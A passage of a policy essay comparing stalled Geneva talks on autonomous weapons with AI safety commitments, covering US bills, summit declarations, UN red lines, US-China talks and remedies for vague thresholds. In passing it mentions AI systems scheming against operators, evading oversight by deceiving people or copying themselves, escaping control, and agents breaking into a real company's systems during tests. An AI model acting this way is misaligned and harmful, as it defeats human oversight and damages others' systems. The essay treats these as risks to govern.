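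The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that plainly distrusts this administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. It mainly objects that nobody outside the government can check whether the action was justified. If officials restrict one company's model and pass another's, the public can't tell whether the first model was more dangerous or its maker was less popular with officials. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

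The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

### How bills in Congress define danger

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares three major federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Officials would therefore decide much of what "dangerous" means after seeing test results.

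The proposals differ in when the question arises. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Courts would decide those cases after the harm, as with Kaplow's standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

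An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, lists dangers more explicitly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. The dangers include loss of control, weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and systems that scheme against their operators. Some of these don't require any deaths, so a model could count as dangerous under the bill without posing a catastrophic risk under California law. But the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

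## Whether AI commitments risk the same deadlock

The governments in Geneva could not settle a definition by majority vote, as a legislature can, because any party could block a decision. Three other conditions made the stalemate worse: some powerful parties gained from delay, nobody had the authority to decide what "control" required, and while the talks failed, every army could carry on as before.

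A lasting deadlock requires a combination of these. Suppose two sisters inherit a house under a will that tells them to sell it at a "fair" price. Neither can sell without the other, and one of them lives there rent-free. She never has to oppose the sale, because she can find every offer unfair. A more precise word than "fair" might not help much, since she could object to something else. Charging her rent or letting a surveyor set the price would help.

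Few AI commitments meet all four conditions:

| | One company's framework | Joint company pledge | Law with a regulator | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every party have to agree? | No, one company decides | Only on the shared text | No, a majority is enough | Usually, among those who sign |
| Do powerful parties gain from delay? | Only if doubtful cases count as safe | Yes | Yes, until the law passes | Yes |
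| Can anyone interpret the term? | The company | Each company for itself | The regulator and the courts | Usually each state for itself |
| Does failure leave everyone free to continue? | Depends on the burden of proof | Yes | Yes, until the law passes | Yes |
| Likeliest failure | Lowered standard | Lowered standard | Arbitrary enforcement or obsolescence | Deadlock, or a text that avoids the question |

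### Companies and regulators

A company that writes its own safety framework can't deadlock with other parties, so the more likely failure is that it lowers its standard, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they revised their frameworks.

In Seoul in 2024, companies avoided a dispute by letting each signatory decide which risks were intolerable. This made the pledge easy to sign. It also means that one company could withhold a model while another released an equally dangerous one, and both would have kept the pledge.

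Common limits would be harder to agree on, because companies have reason to object to measures that favor their competitors. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A limit on loss would suit a company that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture, while a limit on computing power would suit one that trains its models unusually efficiently.

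No company can formally veto a joint pledge, since the others can sign without it. But suppose five developers consider holding back a new kind of model until they can monitor it, and only four agree to wait. If the fifth goes ahead, the four lose customers for little gain in safety. If their frameworks also let them relax their safeguards when a competitor does, as OpenAI's does under certain conditions, one refusal can undo the promise for all five. That refusal would have much the same effect as one country's objection in Geneva, but the company wouldn't have to object publicly.

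Since Seoul, companies have turned to easier subjects. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced "a pair of safety commitments" (Fortune, 2026). One covers research into how people use AI, and the other covers testing models in more languages. Both are voluntary, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a model.

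A law removes the veto and names who interprets its terms, so deadlock is likely only before the law passes. None of the three main proposals in Congress has passed. Once a law passes, the likely failure depends on the kind of term it uses. A fixed number such as 10^26 operations goes out of date, while an open term lets officials treat similar companies differently, as critics feared when Washington restricted particular models in June 2026. Letting a regulator update the number, as the European Commission can, helps keep it current but gives officials more room to treat similar companies differently. Published reasons and court appeals limit that discretion but also slow the regulator down.

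### The shared thresholds promised in Seoul

Agreements between states are the closest parallel to Geneva. The governments' own promise at the AI Seoul Summit was the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The European Union and 27 countries signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

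The signatories made some progress towards a definition. According to the UK government, they agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully assist "non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also named a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without help. They did not decide how much assistance is "meaningful". They intended to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

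The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared threshold. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

A year later in New Delhi, both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, and that the text contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives a total of 91. The declaration's opening (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is about sharing the benefits of AI with all of humanity. According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate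 against threats from advanced AI.

| Text | Who agreed | What it settles about dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, without China | Two kinds of dangerous capability, with thresholds to follow |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | No threshold |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | At least 86 countries, including the US and China | No threshold |

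Governments seem to have dropped the subject of thresholds rather than deadlocked over it as they did in Geneva. There is little public sign that they tabled rival thresholds and blocked each other's. Dropping a subject is easier at a summit than in the CCW because each host chooses a new theme and no standing group has to report on unfinished work. The CCW's expert group has at least kept human control on the agenda for nine years.

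### Red lines and the United Nations

Campaigners tried to revive the idea at the UN in September 2025. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The individual signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as an organisation.

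The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wants "clear and verifiable" red lines but does not endorse any in particular. It leaves their definition to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" and offers examples. One would prohibit weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control", the phrase that negotiators in Geneva had already replaced. This strategy is much like the one Article 36 chose in 2013. Both attracted a long and varied list of supporters, but those supporters may want different things. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any such set of red lines.

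In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, the US objection would have been enough to stop the appointments.

The Assembly could outvote the United States because it was asking the country to do so little. The panel summarises evidence but may not recommend policies or cover military uses of AI. It could still help with a vague term, for instance by reporting how much current models improve a novice's chances of making a pathogen, but it can't decide how much improvement is too much.

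### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and an agreement between the two states needs only two signatures. According to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026), the two presidents agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI. In September they added a channel for handling AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) added in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that nobody had announced who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

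An undefined term does less harm here than in a prohibition. An official who isn't sure whether an incident is "serious" can call anyway, because an unnecessary call does little damage. The danger is that she won't call when she should, because her government may not want to tell its main rival that one of its models has escaped control and can use the undefined threshold as an excuse.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation of AI because he thought it might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders nevertheless agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and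 that they discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described one of these guardrails the next day, as delegates in Geneva began their last night of drafting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving two versions. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A strike by a single loitering munition is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so only the first version would cover the officer with the two radars.

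A person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on is also "involved", so neither version excludes the practice that Article 36 objected to in 2013. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two presidents were probably able to agree on this wording partly because it would change so little in practice.

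Both governments also have reasons to delay anything stricter. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that believes it is behind has a similar reason, since a limit could lock in its disadvantage. However, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods may be more useful than another statement of principle, because governments that test models differently can't tell whether they disagree about a threshold or only about the measurement.

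### Where the comparison misleads

Others have connected the two debates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied their theory of meaningful human control to self-driving cars as well as weapons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in 2020 that how governments handled autonomous weapons would set a precedent for more advanced AI. But people can draw the wrong lesson from a precedent if the problems are too different, and there are good reasons to think that some of them are.

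Part of the dispute about dangerous capabilities is factual, so research can narrow it. In Anthropic's uplift trial of May 2025, each group's score had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Four times as many participants would have cut that to between 6 and 7 points, and might have shown whether the model had crossed the threshold. No trial can resolve for Austria and Czechia whether judgement exercised before launch is enough. Research wouldn't settle what counts as "adequate" safeguards either, because people also disagree about how much risk to accept.

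Armies and AI companies also have different interests. Armies want autonomous weapons for their ability to strike without waiting for a person. AI companies earn little from customers who build biological weapons, and the main drawbacks of a safeguard that blocks those customers are that it uses some computing power and annoys some legitimate biologists, so agreement is easier. AI that automates AI research is closer to the case of autonomous weapons, because the dangerous ability is also the valuable one. A company that gave it up would fall behind, as would an army that gave up autonomy while its enemy was jamming its drones' links to their operators.

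AI commitments also involve far fewer parties. Dozens of armed forces already use weapons with automated functions, while a handful of companies in two countries build the most capable models. That should make bargaining simpler, but each of these companies and governments matters so much that the others can hardly go ahead without it.

The comparison is therefore weakest for a company's biological threshold and strongest for an agreement between governments to limit automated research or military AI. Even there it is imperfect, because delegates could return in 2026 to the same question about human control that they had left open in 2016, whereas a threshold for an AI model may be obsolete before the parties agree on it.

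### Settling part of the term

Negotiators can agree on a minimum core of clear cases and leave the rest of a term undefined, as Crootof suggested with her interpretive floor. The protocol on blinding lasers similarly banned a narrow class of weapons that the main powers were willing to give up. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers a single case, but it is much clearer than a commitment to keep humans "involved" in "major" operations.

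The campaign for red lines describes it as an advantage that they are "the lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. This is also their weakness, because the cases every state will ban are often things none of them intended to do. An example is the weapon China proposed banning, which nobody could switch off and which would kill regardless of target. A narrow ban can also make everything outside it seem acceptable, which is why about 50 states rejected a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in 2011.

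But a core case can cover models that already exist. Governments could agree, for example, that a model has a dangerous capability if it breaks into a real company's systems during a test. OpenAI's agents have already done this, so the rule would have applied to at least one developer.

A related remedy is to list the components of a term. An inspector can check whether a weapon has a timer, or whether a developer's staff respond to an alarm within 30 minutes, without deciding what "control" or "adequate" means. The definition of a cluster munition works like this and has lasted since 2008. In Geneva, however, the list of measures shrank during the final session, and India held that a state might adopt only one or two of them. A system can also satisfy every listed component without satisfying the term itself, as when a weapon stays within its limits on area and time but strikes forty targets.

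The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and separately lists the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the agent was not on the list, but the general ban still made its use illegal. The parties added this family of agents to the list in November 2019.

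AI legislators could copy this by listing required safeguards and keeping a general duty to make them adequate. The main difficulty is that companies will design their safeguards to satisfy the list. If it required only that a developer have filters for dangerous content, Anthropic would have passed during the eleven months when its filters had a gap. A better list would require regular evidence that the filters cover all the traffic they should, and someone would have to keep updating it as attackers found new ways around the filters.

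### Giving someone the last word

In Geneva, each government interprets human control for itself. The states in the Chemical Weapons Convention gave more authority to its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW at the time, signed the call for AI red lines.

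This case supports naming an interpreter to establish what a rule means and who broke it, but an interpreter can't make a powerful government accept the answer. A majority could create the new power because the treaty allows votes when consensus fails. The CCW's parties have never permitted such votes in practice. The inspectors then blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, but Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

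For AI, the harder problem is whom to trust. Company employees have a stake in the result, and outside evaluators such as METR work at the companies' invitation. Government officials have authority, but they may use it against companies they dislike. Splitting the work might help. Scientists would report what a model can do, officials would decide whether that is acceptable, and a court could check the officials' reasons. This process would be slow enough that a developer might finish its next model before the court had ruled on the last one.

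Delay is less harmful if a strict default applies until people agree. The OPCW has such a rule for surprise inspections. When one state demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In the CCW, by contrast, a single state can block a proposal. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether the OPCW rule would work in a confrontation with a major power.

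The record on autonomous weapons is worse. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, asked every country to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on a framework for them. No major military power did so. A default can't bind governments that are content with their freedom until they agree to give it up, so between states this remedy requires much of the agreement it is meant to substitute for.

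A single company or legislature can adopt a default more easily. Anthropic's policy of requiring an affirmative case for safety was one, and Senator Schiff's bill would create another by requiring approval before release. But if one new model in twenty is dangerous, a rule that holds all of them back for testing delays nineteen safe models for each dangerous one it catches. This may well be worthwhile if the delay is a month, but probably not if it is a year.

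### Review dates and smaller groups

A review date should keep a definition from becoming outdated. The CCW's five-year cycle is far too slow for AI. If methods improve threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers could build the same model after five years with about 1/243 of the computing power. A threshold based on computing power would need review at least once a year.

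The expert group's expiring mandate forced governments in Geneva to act in November 2026, and they extended the talks. A deadline puts pressure on whoever would lose if it passed without agreement, which in Geneva meant the supporters of a treaty. If a strict limit on AI stayed in force until the parties agreed on a new one, the pressure would fall on the companies and governments that wanted it loosened.

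Reviews also give people a regular opportunity to weaken a rule, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. A review clause could require whoever proposes a change to first publish the evidence for it and let outsiders respond. This would not stop a company determined to weaken a rule, but it would make it easier to tell whether a change corrects the rule or just weakens it.

If some parties will never agree, the rest can go ahead without them. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the best evidence for this remedy, though the strongest objection is that the largest armies have not joined them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a plausible starting point for a third such treaty.

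For frontier AI, a group of countries without the United States and China would include few of the leading developers, but it could still regulate what they sell there. The European Union can fine a company or restrict its models whether or not the United States agrees, and most developers would rather comply than lose the market. This works less well against a model whose weights anyone can download, or one that a company uses only internally. A country that has never allowed a dangerous model could also still be harmed if someone elsewhere used one to engineer a virus that spread across borders.

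Companies can also form such a group, though competitors who agree to delay their products may breach competition law. Like states, the members give something up while everyone outside the group carries on. Lithuania left the landmine and cluster munitions treaties once it judged that a neighbour that had joined neither was too dangerous. An AI developer in a voluntary group could leave much faster, and in response to a much smaller threat.
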